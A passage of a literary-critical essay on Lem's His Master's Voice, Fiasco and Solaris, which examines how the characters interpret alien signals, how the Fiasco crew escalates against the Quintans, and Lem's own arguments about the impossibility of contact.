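Hogarth was right to be modest. A reader can establish the form of a text without understanding it, just as someone who knows no Latin can show that a Latin sentence is a palindrome. Inferring the subject from the form requires a further premise about what sort of thing usually has that form. A loop with no gaps might describe a cycle, but it might also come from a sender who didn't think about gaps, or from a natural source that emits continuously. Since Lem supplies none of the mathematics, readers cannot tell whether or how Hogarth excluded these possibilities.

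### Frog Eggs and a stream that favours life

Meanwhile, physicists and biochemists treated part of the signal as instructions for a synthesis and used them to make a substance. Two teams made it in slightly different forms. One was a thick liquid, which its makers called Frog Eggs. The other looked like a slab of red meat and drove nearby insects into a frenzy, so it was called Lord of the Flies, the meaning of the name Beelzebub. Majewski describes the narrator peering at it through a small pane of bullet-proof glass, in a deep well full of guards in protective overalls. According to In Tenure Veritas' *When there are no answers* (2022), a post on an elections scholar's blog, the substance resembles an organism that starts its own nuclear reaction and feeds on it.

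Using part of the signal in this way is different from understanding it. A computer will play any file as sound if told to treat it as a recording. A spreadsheet of household accounts played this way makes a harsh noise. The noise is the same every time and changes if the accounts change, but nobody learns from it what the family spent on food.

Treating the signal as a recipe was probably not a complete mistake. A random set of chemical instructions would presumably yield sludge, but the Project got Frog Eggs, a material that sustains itself by nuclear reactions. Two teams also obtained much the same material, which is further evidence for this reading. But their results differed, so the instructions, as the scientists read them, left room for choice, and they covered only part of the signal. Some scientists thought that the signal might be a genome and Frog Eggs the protoplasm of the beings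 who sent it. Others could as easily have called it a fuel, a tool or a by-product. The Project may have followed some of the instructions successfully without learning what the whole set was meant to produce.

The biologist Romney achieved the third success without reading the signal. He concentrated the neutrino stream on certain large molecules and found that they became more resistant to decay. Living things are made of the same molecules, so the stream seemed to favour life. This led Hogarth to theorize that a benevolent civilization had been sowing life throughout the universe, perhaps for eons, and he never quite gave up the theory.

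Sunlight also favours life, but few people conclude from this that somebody sends it. To connect Romney's effect with a message, one would want to compare the stream with a second stream of the same energy but a scrambled pattern. If the scrambled stream protected the molecules equally well, the effect would come from the neutrinos themselves, not their sequence.

Life may instead suit the stream because it developed there, much as fish suit water, and nobody need have intended it. Ćirković points out that in the novel the source had been active for a billion years or more. If it was already there when life began, the first organisms arose in the stream and would have been built from molecules that lasted well in it. Ćirković adds a difficulty for every version of the idea, including those without Senders. A stream that helped life to start on Earth should have helped it on many other planets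 in the Galaxy, which raises the question of why humans have met nobody else.

### Burning books and a cathedral plan

Hogarth sums up these achievements in the passage that names the myth of cognitive universality, which Simons quotes as a belief in "our readiness to receive and comprehend information absolutely new". Hogarth complains that the myth survived the Project intact, although people had done no more with the message than a savage who warms himself at a fire of burning books written by the wisest of men and believes he has profited greatly from his find.

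The word "savage" has aged badly, but the comparison fits Frog Eggs exactly. The man burning the books gets real warmth and is right to be glad of it, but the warmth comes from the paper, and a book of nonsense would burn just as well. He learns nothing from it about what their authors wrote.

Later in the novel, Hogarth says that the scientists failed because the object described in the signal had no place among human concepts. He compares it to the plan of a cathedral sent to australopithecines, the small-brained relatives of humans who lived in Africa millions of years ago, or a library opened to Neanderthals. This comparison makes a much stronger claim than the one with the man at the fire. That man is ignorant, but he is as human as the people who wrote the books and could learn to read them if somebody taught him. An australopithecine would have been incapable of building a cathedral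 from a plan, however much it was taught. The Neanderthals fall somewhere between the two, because nobody knows what a Neanderthal child could have learned in a school.

Hogarth's evidence shows only that the Project failed to read the signal, which is what one would expect if humans could never read it, but also if they needed another two centuries. An australopithecine looking at the plan could not tell whether he could ever understand it, and neither could a clever apprentice in his first week. In Tenure Veritas argues that one usually cannot tell beforehand whether an unsolved problem is unsolvable. Mathematicians can sometimes prove that a problem has no solution, but nobody on the Project proves this about the signal. The post advises treating every problem as solvable while accepting that any particular attempt may fail.

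The history of the signal gives some support to this advice. The myth is defined in two parts, receiving and comprehending, and for nearly all of human history people could not even receive the neutrino stream, though it was passing through them. Then physicists built a good enough detector and, as Ćirković observes, the signal became detectable in a single jump. Comprehension may not follow the same course, since acquiring a concept is different from building an instrument, but the example is a reason not to infer a permanent limit from a present one. Simons, who drew a similar lesson from the history of electromagnetism, thinks Lem goes too far in treating contact as doomed.

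Both of Hogarth's images also assume that there was a book, or a plan. The Project never established that.

### Explanations without a test

Towards the end of the novel, new scientists bring the weary researchers three radical hypotheses, by Ćirković's count, including that the signal has a natural source. According to In Tenure Veritas, this hypothesis links the neutrinos to a universe that alternately expands and collapses, a cosmology that seemed more plausible in 1968 than it does now. Among those who believe the signal is a message, The Modern Novel reports interpretations ranging from biochemical instructions to instructions for war. Hogarth still believes that it comes from life-giving benefactors.

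Each hypothesis explains part of the evidence. A recipe would explain Frog Eggs, a benefactor would explain Romney's molecules, and a natural source would explain why the message has no silences and nothing to make it easier to read. With some effort, supporters of each hypothesis can also explain the rest. Those who favour a natural source can call Frog Eggs a chemical accident, and those who favour a benefactor can say that the Senders were writing for someone cleverer.

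Scientists ordinarily break such a tie by changing something and watching what happens, or by finding another case. The Project can do neither. Its signal repeats without variation about every seventeen days, so further listening yields the same digits. Nobody can interrupt or alter the source. The neutrinos come from a patch of sky several times as wide as the full Moon, around the brightest star of Canis Minor, but this doesn't narrow down who or what produces them. If anyone sent them, they did so long ago and may be extinct. Finding ten similar streams whose periods followed some physical law would give astronomers strong grounds for a natural explanation, but the Project has only one stream.

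Still, the hypotheses are untestable only in the scientists' situation, because a correct reading of the signal would test them. If somebody worked out the whole recipe and it predicted, step by step, a substance that nobody had yet made, the idea that the signal came from a natural process would become very hard to defend. But the scientists cannot find out whether such a reading is possible until they have produced one.

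*Space for Writing* (Hayles 1986) describes the novel as a closed system that Lem opens step by step, until judgment is so mixed up with interpretation that nobody can close the question. This captures how it feels to read the later chapters, where every theory reflects its author's temperament. But interpretation alone does not prevent people from settling questions. Historians interpret too, and they still drop a theory when the date on a letter contradicts it. Hogarth's colleagues have many theories but no comparable evidence to test them against.

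### The weapon that did not work

The Pentagon funds the project because the signal might have military uses, and for a while it appears to. The scientist Donald Prothero notices that Frog Eggs seems able to move the energy of a nuclear explosion to a distant point almost instantly. Culture.pl calls this TREX, for "transportable explosions", while the blurb calls it the "TX effect". A state with such a weapon could destroy an enemy's cities without launching anything, and Hogarth fears that this would wreck the balance of deterrence, in which each side refrains from attacking because the other could strike back.

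Prothero tells Hogarth about the effect. If they report it, the military will develop it, but if they do nothing, somebody else may find it, since their colleagues have access to the same substance and a rival state might discover it too. They decide to experiment in secret until they know whether the effect is real. The Pentagon finds out and takes control of the whole Project. Several leading scientists, including Hogarth, resign and then return in exchange for token concessions. Some colleagues consider the secrecy unpatriotic and shun the two men.

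The weapon then turns out to be useless, because the error in placing the explosion grows with distance. Suppose the error is a twentieth of the range. At ten kilometres the blast might be 500 metres off, which matters little with a nuclear bomb, but an army can already deliver a bomb that far by ordinary means. At 10,000 kilometres it might be 500 kilometres off, and an attack on one country could hit its neighbour.

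Hogarth takes the failure as proof of the Senders' foresight. He thinks they knew their message might reach creatures who would look for weapons in it, and wrote it so that those creatures would find none. Rodnianskaia (1986), in *Two Faces of Stanislaw Lem*, explains Hogarth's reasoning as a belief in an intelligence so superior that it could separate the force of life from death.

How strongly the failure suggests that the Senders guarded against misuse depends on how likely the weapon was to fail without a safeguard. Suppose Hogarth had previously thought it 50 per cent likely that they had included one, and that a safeguard was sure to make the weapon fail. Most physical effects make poor weapons. If an unguarded effect of this sort fails nine times in ten, the failure should raise his confidence only to about 53 per cent. He might reply that Frog Eggs came alarmingly close to being a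 weapon, and that such a promising effect would fail only one time in ten without a safeguard. His confidence should then rise to about 91 per cent. He has no way to choose between these failure rates, because he knows of only one such effect.

The experiment was a real test of his belief in kind Senders, though a weak one, if he would have given up that belief had the weapon worked. If he would have blamed human wickedness instead, the experiment could not have counted against the belief, so the weapon's failure is not evidence for it.

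Hogarth's inference also conflicts with his own picture of the Project. If the scientists only used the signal as someone might burn books for warmth, Frog Eggs was an accident the Senders never planned. They would then deserve no more credit for its harmlessness than an author would if his burning books failed to set fire to the house. To treat the failed weapon as the Senders' work, Hogarth has to assume that they intended people to make Frog Eggs, and therefore that the Project had understood much more than he usually allows.

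Hogarth never fully resolves this. Rodnianskaia finds that the agonized last words of the memoir seem to betray his faith in the Senders' perfect ethics. In a late passage that Vannatta quotes, Hogarth asks whether years of humiliation had led him to invent "the only equivalent available to me of holiness", a myth that he then rejected out of ignorance and ill will. He may well be right about where the belief came from, which would explain why he held it on so little evidence. But a belief that began as a hope can still be true, and the neutrino signal, which repeats every seventeen days, does not depend on what Hogarth needed it to be.

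## Fiasco: how an attempt at contact becomes an attack

Unlike Hogarth's colleagues, who could not question the Senders, the crew in *Fiasco* can test their ideas about the Quintans by flying to them, sending signals and watching how they respond. But most of these tests are also threats, and the Quintans' reaction to a threat reveals little about how they would have behaved without one.

The novel (*Fiasko*, the Polish edition; Lem, 2019) opens on Saturn's moon Titan with a mistake that one question would have prevented. A spaceport calls down a young pilot, Angus Parvis, because it needs his passenger, who is not on board. When Parvis asks why nobody checked with him, the controllers say they were certain the passenger was aboard. He then learns that his old commander, Pirx, is one of three men missing in a region of unpredictable geysers. Parvis goes after them in a giant walking machine,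 gets into danger himself, and uses an emergency device that freezes him instantly. More than a century later, doctors on the starship Eurydice revive one of the frozen men, who may be Parvis or Pirx. He cannot remember who he was and takes the name Mark Tempe.

The Eurydice is on its way to Quinta, where scientists have detected a civilization with roughly human-level technology. Accounts disagree about which star Quinta orbits. Johnson's *Communication breakdown* calls it Zeta Harpyiae, while the Polish edition has a chapter named "Beta Harpii", though that title might not refer to Quinta's sun. The plot doesn't depend on which star it is.

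### A short time for contact

During the voyage, the physicist Lauger explains to Tempe that civilizations are ready for contact only for a short period. An expedition that comes too early finds nobody able to answer, just as nobody in medieval France could have answered a radio message. One that comes too late may find that the inhabitants have destroyed themselves, or have changed so much that they have nothing to say to visitors.

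If a species lasts a million years and is open to contact for a thousand of them, a visitor arriving at a random moment has one chance in a thousand of finding it open. Astronomers can improve the odds by choosing a planet that already shows signs of technology. But the light carrying those signs left the planet long ago, and the ship still has to make the journey, so the species may no longer be open to contact when it arrives.

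According to Heller's (2021) guide to the novel's characters, Lauger argues that the expedition must be prepared to leave without having communicated. If visitors so easily come at the wrong time, a planet's silence is an ordinary result and nobody's fault.

The same theory can also support impatience. If the period is short and the crew happen to have arrived during it, every month without an answer uses some of it up. Going home could mean losing the only chance, because the next ship would come too late. A crew who think this way will count waiting as a failure, even though nothing has gone wrong yet. They will feel this more strongly if they also believe, as this crew come to, that the planet's inhabitants are about to destroy themselves. Lauger cannot argue the point with them, because he is not among the ten people who go on to Quinta in a smaller ship, the Hermes.

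### The captain, the computer and the priest

Father Arago, an elderly monk, travels on the Hermes as a physician and moral adviser. Heller calls him a Dominican, while All The Tropes' *Fiasco (novel)* calls him a Jesuit. Early on, he gets the captain, Steergard, to state the terms of the mission, which are to seek contact peacefully and to go home if the Quintans do not want it.

According to Kirkus Reviews, Steergard's orders are simply to make contact, and he will do so even if he destroys the Quintans in the process. The two accounts fit different stages of the story, since Steergard keeps the aim of contact throughout but gradually abandons the condition Arago attached to it.

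Steergard has trained as a military commander, and Heller thinks his way of seeing drives the whole plot. At the first sign of danger he starts thinking in terms of attack and defence, and he then interprets all the evidence as part of a war. This kind of mistake is hard to correct from the inside, because each event he reads as hostile becomes a reason to read the next one the same way. A long list of hostile acts may therefore rest on a single doubtful judgment at the start.

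The ship's computer is called DEUS, Latin for "god" and short for Digital Engrammic Universal System. In the original it is called GOD, for General Operational Device. It performs superbly in an emergency, and Kirkus Reviews credits its reactions with helping to save the ship. It is much less useful in the crew's debates. Johnson describes its analyses as equivocal and says they fail to dissuade the more militant crew members, such as the pilot Harrach, who soon wants to use force indiscriminately.

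The difference is justified because a computer dodging an approaching object needs only the object's mass, position and speed, which instruments can supply, whereas no instrument on the Hermes measures what the Quintans want. An honest analysis of five possible motives will probably leave several defensible policies, and the crew still have to choose one. DEUS is right to equivocate, but this makes its report easy for a determined man to overrule.

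### The escalation in outline

The table lists the main moves in order. Its third column gives explanations that the crew's evidence did not rule out, whether or not anyone on board proposed them.

| What the crew saw | What they inferred | What else would explain it | What they did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinta's radio sources start jamming as the Hermes approaches, and nobody answers its signals | Rival powers are in conflict | The Quintans have noticed the ship and want no contact | Stayed hidden and kept investigating |
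| Two dead satellites contain virus-like molecules | The satellites are military, and an enemy sabotaged them | Accident, decay or a deliberate method of disposal | Captured the satellites and developed the theory of a cold war |
| A fusion device lies abandoned on the moon | The device belongs to the same conflict | The Quintans finished the project or lost interest in it | Sent down an unmanned probe, the Gabriel |
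| Four missiles pursue the probe | The Quintans are hostile | The missiles were inspecting or escorting an intruder | Blamed the Quintans after the probe blew itself up and took the missiles with it |
| A large mass suddenly forms near the Hermes | The Quintans have attacked | They were defending themselves against a ship that had already destroyed four of their craft | Set out to implode the moon as a show of strength |
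| Quintan missiles hit some of the rockets, and pieces of the moon fall on the planet | The Quintans brought the damage on themselves | They were trying to protect their moon | Kept pressing for contact and projected pictures on the clouds |
| The Quintans invite the ship to land | The invitation may be a trap | They liked the pictures, or they feared another bombardment | Sent an unmanned copy of the Hermes |
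| The copy is disabled or destroyed before it lands | The Quintans are treacherous | They found that the ship was empty and took it for a bomb | Shattered the ice ring around the planet and threatened to destroy all life there |
| The Quintans agree to receive an envoy | The threat has worked | The inference is probably right, but compliance reveals nothing else about them | Sent Tempe, with an attack to follow if he missed a signal |
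| Tempe misses his signal | The Quintans have harmed him or are holding him | He is busy and has forgotten the time | Attacked |

### Noise, wreckage and a cold war

The timing of the jamming is the best clue to its meaning. It started as the Hermes approached, just after Quinta had done other things that suggested its inhabitants knew someone was coming, so it probably had something to do with the visitors. If the Quintans were jamming each other as part of an old war, the coincidence would need an explanation. They may have feared that a rival would speak to the strangers first, but this assumes that rivals exist, which is what the crew is trying to prove. Some of the noise might even have been compressed conversation, like the message Hogarth thought he had in the neutrino signal.

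The satellites gave the crew their first physical evidence. Heller points out that nobody can understand an alien machine without knowing its use, and that the crew assumed human purposes instead. The two satellites they picked up were also already dead, and dead satellites are more likely than working ones to contain whatever makes satellites fail. They were therefore weak evidence about the condition of the rest.

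The abandoned device on the moon is even weaker evidence. Between 1969 and 1972, twelve astronauts walked on Earth's Moon and left cars, cameras and scientific instruments behind. Nobody walked there again for more than fifty years. The Americans had won the race to the Moon and did not want to keep paying for landings, but a visitor who found the cars might imagine a catastrophe or a blockade.

Even so, the theory of a cold war isn't foolish. It accounts for the jamming, the sabotaged satellites and the deserted moon together, so it deserves more attention than a separate explanation for each. The satellites had also failed before the crew touched them, so the humans had not caused that damage. Kirkus Reviews goes too far, though, in saying that Steergard is forced to conclude that rival factions are fighting a permanent space war. The crew needed to see Quintans firing on other Quintans,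 or to receive contradictory messages from different parts of the planet, to support that conclusion.

The crew were readier to believe it because they thought arms races were natural. In a passage that Johnson quotes, Lem traces the arms race to prehistoric ape-men who used antelope thighbones as clubs. But even a history that long covers only one planet. The crew had no second civilization to compare it with, so they could not tell which parts of it were typical, or whether to expect arms races wherever there are tools.

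The theory also became very hard to refute once the crew had adopted it. If the Quintans attacked, a hostile faction was in charge. If they were silent, the factions had paralysed one another. If they sent an invitation, it could have come from a faction that wanted an ally. Because the theory explained all three equally well, it could not help the crew predict which would come next.

### A probe, a jolt and a moon

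The crew named their probe Gabriel, after the angel who told Mary she would bear a son, and one chapter of the novel is called "Annunciation". They had programmed the probe's computer to keep the main engine out of Quintan hands, because they believed the engine gave them a technological advantage. When the four missiles closed in, the computer improvised a way to destroy the probe, and the explosion destroyed the missiles too. The computer had followed its instructions, but the crew had apparently not considered how an exploding probe would look to the Quintans.

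The humans knew that their own unmanned rocket was peaceful but could not tell whether the four Quintan rockets were. The Quintans were no better able to judge the human rocket. It had dropped towards them from a hidden ship and blown up when they approached. A cautious government on Earth would probably have concluded that it was a weapon. The crew wanted to greet the Quintans without revealing a military secret, and the precautions they took to protect it ruined the greeting.

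The attack on the Hermes is the crew's strongest evidence of hostility. A large mass forms beside the ship almost instantly, and the ship automatically raises a shield, which jerks the ship out of the way. Heller says that the sudden change from weightlessness to high gravity helped convince the men that somebody had attacked them. But their own shield caused the jolt, which would have been just as violent if the mass had been harmless.

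The mass was still there, and a natural process seems unlikely to happen to produce one next to a spacecraft, so the crew were probably right that they had been the target. They had less reason to infer aggression, because they had already taken two satellites and blown up four missiles, and a defender might have acted the same way as an aggressor. The crew decided they had to show that they could not be driven away.

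The humans chose to destroy the moon because no government on Quinta could hide that from its population. They planned to make the moon implode. Explosions all around it would push its material towards the centre, each holding in the debris from the opposite side. If some of the charges failed, material would escape through the gap. Quintan missiles destroyed several of the human rockets just before impact, so the pressure became uneven and large fragments fell on the planet.

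The crew blamed the Quintans for this, and fewer fragments would have fallen if the Quintans had held their fire. But the crew should have expected them to shoot, because the Quintans saw rockets converging on their moon and had no way of knowing that the explosion was meant to be controlled. The demonstration was unsafe because it depended on frightened spectators doing nothing.

The crew had come to learn what the Quintans were like, but their bombardment made the most obvious evidence, Quintan hostility, nearly worthless. Either a peaceful or an aggressive civilization might fight back after losing its moon, so further missiles would not help show which kind the Quintans were. Students of international conflict call this sort of sequence a spiral, in which each side's defence looks like aggression to the other.

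### A fairy tale and an empty ship

Tempe and Arago then propose a gentler plan, in which the crew will project cartoons on Quinta's clouds and tell the inhabitants a fairy tale. It is the first approach that the inhabitants answer with an invitation.

Pictures might work better than signals because a viewer doesn't need a code table to notice that one figure is chasing another. But the viewer must still recognize the moving patches of light as figures and understand that they stand for something. If the invitation was a response to the story, the Quintans shared at least some of these abilities with the people who drew it.

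The crew could not tell what had prompted the invitation. The Quintans may have enjoyed the fairy tale, or they may have thought it wise to humour the crew, who had just wrecked the moon and were projecting the pictures with a giant lens that could also focus its beam into a weapon. To find out which, the crew would have had to show the cartoons before making any threats, when a reply would have been better evidence of interest.

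Next the crew tested the invitation by sending an unmanned copy of the Hermes. If the hosts were treacherous, they would attack the copy and the crew would lose nobody. Heller says the Quintans apparently incapacitated it, while in other accounts they destroyed it shortly before it landed.

The test could have worked only if honest hosts would have let the decoy land. But Quintans who feared the visitors might well have tried to stop a ship they discovered was empty, even if their invitation had been sincere. They had the same reason to stop it as treacherous Quintans, so its loss was poor evidence of treachery. Although the crew had told the lie in this exchange, they treated the loss as proof that the Quintans were lying.

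In retaliation, the crew turned the beam on the huge ring of ice that the Quintans had built around their planet. The ring broke up, and the falling pieces caused massive destruction. The crew had never found out what the ring was for.

### The envoy

Steergard then threatens to destroy all life on Quinta unless its inhabitants communicate. He feels guilty about the damage already done and says he would not carry out the threat. The Quintans cannot know this, and they agree to receive an envoy.

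Tempe goes down alone and must answer a call signal from the Hermes at regular intervals. If he doesn't, Steergard will attack. This is meant to protect Tempe by making it dangerous to harm him. It also turns a threat that Steergard had privately disowned into a procedure, so he no longer has to decide to attack, only to do what he said he would.

The landing site seems deserted. Tempe explores, becomes absorbed in what he finds, and realizes too late that he has missed the signal and is far from his radio. The Hermes fires before he can do anything. According to Heller, the attack destroys Tempe and the area around him, but in other accounts it engulfs the whole planet.

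The crew's last mistake therefore concerns another human being. Tempe speaks their language, has lived with them for months and wants the mission to succeed, yet they still draw the wrong conclusion from his silence. They could have considered several ordinary explanations, such as a broken radio or Tempe losing track of the time. The controllers on Titan had been just as certain about a passenger they could have asked about. In both cases, people acted before getting the information they lacked, and the mistake didn't depend on anything mysterious about the other person's mind.

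### The case for going home

Arago argued for leaving. Heller says in his character guide that Arago alone held to the position all the leaders had accepted at the start, that if the Quintans did not wish to communicate, the humans should leave them in peace. Arago also argued that the crew should risk their own lives rather than the Quintans'. Heller says in his summary of the novel that the crew never considered that the Quintans might simply want to be left alone. He must mean the hypotheses they worked with at Quinta, because they had discussed beforehand what to do if the Quintans did not want contact, and Arago kept reminding them of it.

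Tempe joined Arago in urging peaceful methods, but he longed to see the Quintans, and better methods of contact were no use when the Quintans wanted no contact at all. The physicist Nakamura, whom Johnson describes as having a kind of Zen equanimity, does not seem to have changed the outcome either.

The crew had better reasons to stay than their behaviour suggests. The Quintans might not all have wanted the same thing. If a government was jamming the radio, some of its subjects may have been desperate to talk, and leaving would have meant complying with its censorship. The crew also believed that Quinta was heading for mutual destruction, and leaving its people to that would not obviously have been kind. According to Lauger's theory, there might also be no second chance to make contact.

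None of this justified attacking. If a faction on Quinta wanted help, it had not asked for any, and a moon falling on the planet would injure both friends and censors. The belief that Quinta was doomed was a guess based on two satellites and some noise. Leaving might also have been a mistake, but another expedition could have tried to correct it.

The crew's third choice was to stay hidden and watch. Arago holds that meaningful communication has to be voluntary on both sides. He is surely right about conversation, but understanding doesn't always need consent. A biologist can learn how a wolf pack lives without the wolves' agreement. Several years of observation might have revealed whether Quintans fought each other and what the ice ring was for. In a line Johnson quotes, the civilization's nearness became "a separating distance that mocked their attempts" to reach the heart of it. Patient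 observation would have given the crew less reason for that frustration.

### What Tempe saw

According to Penguin's description of *Fiasco* (2018), ugly mounds cover Quinta, and a web-like network hangs from spindly poles. Near the landing site, Tempe finds living things that Heller describes as a cross between trees and fungus. Tempe opens one of the mounds with a small shovel, and just before the attack reaches him, he understands that he has seen the Quintans.

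Tempe has no time to tell anybody, and Lem adds no explanation. If Tempe is right, he has corrected the most basic mistake, which was to walk among the inhabitants believing that nobody was there. But he may be wrong. He has only a few seconds, badly wants to see a Quintan, and has examined only one mound. The growths might be crops or something like coral.

Even if he is right, the discovery explains very little. Seeing what the Quintans look like doesn't tell him why they jammed the radio, whether they were at war, or who sent the invitation. He would need someone to explain these things. He cannot even tell how creatures that look rooted to the ground built missiles and a ring of ice.

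Seeing that the Quintans were mounds might have been a useful beginning. An expedition could then have investigated how they sense things, how they move materials, and whether the network on the poles connects them, without first working out what a Quintan thinks. Tempe has only until the Hermes fires to pursue such questions, while the solarists had a century to study their ocean.

### The Quintans in the mirror

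About a third of the way through the novel, Tempe looks in a mirror and murmurs, "You'll see the Quintans." Peter Swirski emphasizes this moment in "Fiasco," a chapter of his book *Stanislaw Lem: Philosopher of the Future* (2015), where he argues that the aliens are only an allegorical reflection of ourselves. He connects the slaughter on Quinta with humanity's capacity to destroy itself and reads the novel as a warning that a small accident in the balance of power could lead to total devastation on Earth.

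The line may also have a plainer meaning, with Tempe just promising his reflection that he will get to see the Quintans. That is what he most wants, and on the last page he does see them. Lem could have intended both meanings. The allegory doesn't depend on the mirror, because the parallels with the Cold War run through the whole plot.

The allegory is harder to reconcile with Swirski's other claim, that the humans cannot get past the Quintans' "indelibly alien character". If the Quintans stand for us, readers should be able to understand them quite well. Swirski himself writes that the humans overrule the Quintans' wish to be left alone. That wish is a reasonable inference from the jamming and the silence, and if a critic can infer it from the evidence in the novel, the crew might have inferred it too. On this reading, the Quintans' bodies and machines are alien, but their main purpose is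 familiar to people.

Both claims can hold if the reflection lies in the crew's theory rather than in the Quintans. Heller reads the novel this way. The men see the twentieth-century arms race in thin evidence, so the Quinta they describe is largely Earth. Snaut makes a similar point in *Solaris* when he accuses explorers of wanting mirrors. On this reading, the real Quintans remain unknown, and the resemblance is a mistake that Lem wants readers to notice. Swirski, however, treats the local cold war as real, since he says the humans let themselves be drawn into it. The novel shows Quinta almost entirely through the crew's reports, so it doesn't give enough evidence to decide between the two readings.

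Either way, *Fiasco* supports epistemic pessimism less strongly than *Solaris* does. If Swirski is right that the Quintans resemble us, they are not beyond human understanding, and if Heller is right, the crew never looked at them carefully enough to find out. Lem.pl calls the strangeness in the novel inscrutable, and The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction describes the book as an assault on human pretensions to knowledge. The crew is certainly overconfident. But "inscrutable" implies that nobody could have understood the Quintans, and the crew bombarded them before anyone had seriously tried.

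## What Lem said he meant, and how critics disagree

In a December 2002 statement on Lem.pl, Lem wrote that with the ocean of *Solaris* he had only wanted to imagine a human encounter with something that certainly exists but "cannot be reduced to human concepts, ideas or images". He also pointed out that he had called his book *Solaris* and not *Love in Outer Space*, after some American reviewers described Steven Soderbergh's new film of it as a love story. Lem had not seen the film.

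Lem complained that science fiction nearly always assumed that aliens play some sort of game with us, usually war, and that sooner or later we can learn the rules. He wanted to remove anything that might lead readers to treat the ocean in *Solaris* as a person, but even he found this hard. He said that one should speak neither of a thinking nor of a non-thinking ocean, yet in the same short statement he credited it with voluntary actions, stubbornness and an ego. He also said that contact did take place, in some strange manner, so by his own account the solarists met the ocean but failed to understand it.

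Lem's 2002 statement about *Solaris* is a very well-informed reading of the novel, but it came forty-one years later and is weak evidence of what he intended while writing it. Lem more or less admitted this. He said that the book had poured out of him without a plan, and in 1986 he warned Csicsery-Ronay against assuming that Lem had set out to write about futile attempts at contact. *Seeking Only Man* (Balcerzan 1975) reports that Lem wrote on the flyleaf of the first edition of *His Master's Voice* that he did not completely understand *Solaris*.

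Lem also told Csicsery-Ronay that critics were entirely wrong to think each of his novels had one correct interpretation, which he knew and they had to find. This is consistent with his quickness to tell film-makers and reviewers that they had missed the point, since an author can reject some readings without believing that only one is correct. Lem's comments are more useful for excluding readings than for establishing one.

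### The quarrel with Tarkovsky

Lem had made similar complaints in person to Andrei Tarkovsky, whose film of *Solaris* appeared in 1972. In a 1987 book of conversations with Stanisław Bereś, excerpted on Lem.pl, Lem recalled telling Tarkovsky that he had made *Crime and Punishment*, not *Solaris*. Lem thought the film was about an abominable Kelvin who had driven Harey to suicide and then felt guilty. Tarkovsky had added Kelvin's parents and an aunt, put a hut on an island at the end, and cut most of the solaristics. In the novel, Kelvin decides to stay on the planet without any hope, and Lem found the film's hut and island sentimental.

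Lem admitted that he had watched only twenty minutes of the second part of Tarkovsky's film, though he knew the screenplay well. He therefore knew what Tarkovsky had left out, but he had little basis for judging how strange the ocean looked on screen.

Tarkovsky answered, in remarks quoted in Far Out Magazine's *The reason why Stanisław Lem was furious about Andrei Tarkovsky's adaptation*, that the novel was about human reason meeting the Unknown, but also about the moral conflicts that scientific discoveries set off. Lem partly supported this reading in his 2002 statement, where he said that the ocean found a guilt or a shameful secret in each of the men. Their real disagreement was over how much weight each theme deserved. Kelvin could have suffered from guilt on Earth, but on Solaris he also meets something that can rebuild a dead woman from his memory. A film that keeps the guilt but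 drops the solaristics gives viewers little reason to wonder how or why this happens.

Lem told Bereś that Harey's reappearance illustrated an idea one could derive almost from Immanuel Kant, that of the thing in itself, which nobody can reach. Kant held that people know things only as they appear to human senses and understanding, never as they are in themselves. He meant this to apply to everything, including ordinary objects such as teacups, yet people can say what a teacup is for and predict what will happen if it is dropped. Solarists cannot explain or predict the ocean in this way, so it must be hard to understand for some further reason. Since Lem said "almost", he was probably borrowing Kant's idea of something beyond human reach without the rest of the theory.

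### An argument in five steps

Lem gave such a reason elsewhere. In one of his last e-mails to the critic Peter Swirski, quoted in Lin Xin's *Solaris – the world of "alien(ated/ing) consciousness"* (2025), he wrote that meaningful contact with extraterrestrial intelligences "is simply not possible" because the paths that evolution takes are almost limitless in their diversity and distribution. Together with remarks in his other works, this gives roughly the following argument.

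1. Whether life and intelligence arise on a planet, and in what form, depends on a long series of accidents.
2. Different accidents lead to different bodies, senses and needs, and later to different cultures and technologies.
3. Creatures form their concepts by using those bodies and cultures to deal with their surroundings.
4. Two species that evolved separately may therefore share few concepts, and nothing guarantees that they share enough to understand each other.
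5. Meaningful contact between them is impossible.

Lem defends the opening step in "The World as Holocaust", his review of an invented book, where he says that humans owe their existence to catastrophes that happened at the right place and time, and to others that didn't happen. One example is the asteroid that killed off the dinosaurs. He had approached the next step in *Summa Technologiae* (1964), his treatise on the future of technology. In its chapter on cosmic civilizations, he asks why astronomers see no engineering on the scale of the stars, and he disputes the assumption that every civilization must keep expanding as ours has. This argument is about what astronomers should expect to detect, and it doesn't yet imply that they couldn't understand what they found.

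Lem's own statements give less support to the claim about concepts. The claim appears most fully in a pamphlet by Grattenstrom, the eccentric in *Solaris* who finds traces of the human body in all of physics. In 1986 Lem said that physicists no longer had the help that people naturally get from their senses and personal experience, but were making progress anyway and could describe quarks that no one can picture. He concluded that science was advancing beyond human comprehension, so he evidently thought that people could have a successful theory of something without understanding it.

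A parable in *Summa Technologiae*, which Lin Xin retells, clarifies the distinction. Astrophysicists observe a kitchen from far away and treat the three people in it, Mr Smith, a puritanical aunt and a lodger, as heavenly bodies. Whenever the aunt goes down to the basement, the other two kiss. A Ptolemy puts the sink at the centre of the universe, a Newton proposes a law of mutual attraction, and an Einstein thinks that the erotic masses curve the space around them. Once telescopes are good enough to show arms and legs, a Heisenberg concludes that the kissing happens by chance. Any of these men might predict the next kiss, but none has noticed that Mr Smith is having an affair.

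Lin Xin takes the parable as a sign that Lem had given up and set a limit to scientific inquiry. But the parable is funny because readers see at once what is happening, and the astrophysicists would see it too if somebody let them into the kitchen. They have the concept of an affair but haven't thought to apply it. The parable shows how a theory can predict well and still miss what is happening, but it leaves open whether anyone is permanently unable to understand it.

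Lem's claims about contact differ in strength, but critics often treat them as the same. In the passage on the myth of cognitive universality, he denied only that humans are ready to understand everything, so understanding is not guaranteed. In 2002 he called the ocean beyond human comprehension and untranslatable into human language "or into anything else". This made understanding impossible, but only for one being he had invented. He extended the impossibility to all extraterrestrial minds only in his e-mail to Swirski, and the reason he gave there doesn't support such a broad claim.

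Great diversity among civilizations makes any particular one unlikely to resemble ours, but it does not make it unlikely that at least one does. If one in a thousand were enough like us for conversation, the probability of finding at least one such civilization among a thousand that developed independently would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. Lem thought intelligence extremely rare, so he might answer that there are far fewer than a thousand. But then contact would fail because nobody was near enough to talk to, not because of a limit on understanding. Lem mentioned distribution as well as diversity, so he may have meant both obstacles.

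To show that understanding between species is impossible, and not just that it isn't guaranteed, Lem would also have to rule out that one species could learn another's concepts. He asserts that this is impossible with the ocean. He gives no argument in the e-mail that it is impossible for minds in general, and philosophers disagree about whether there could be one.

### Why Hogarth is not Lem

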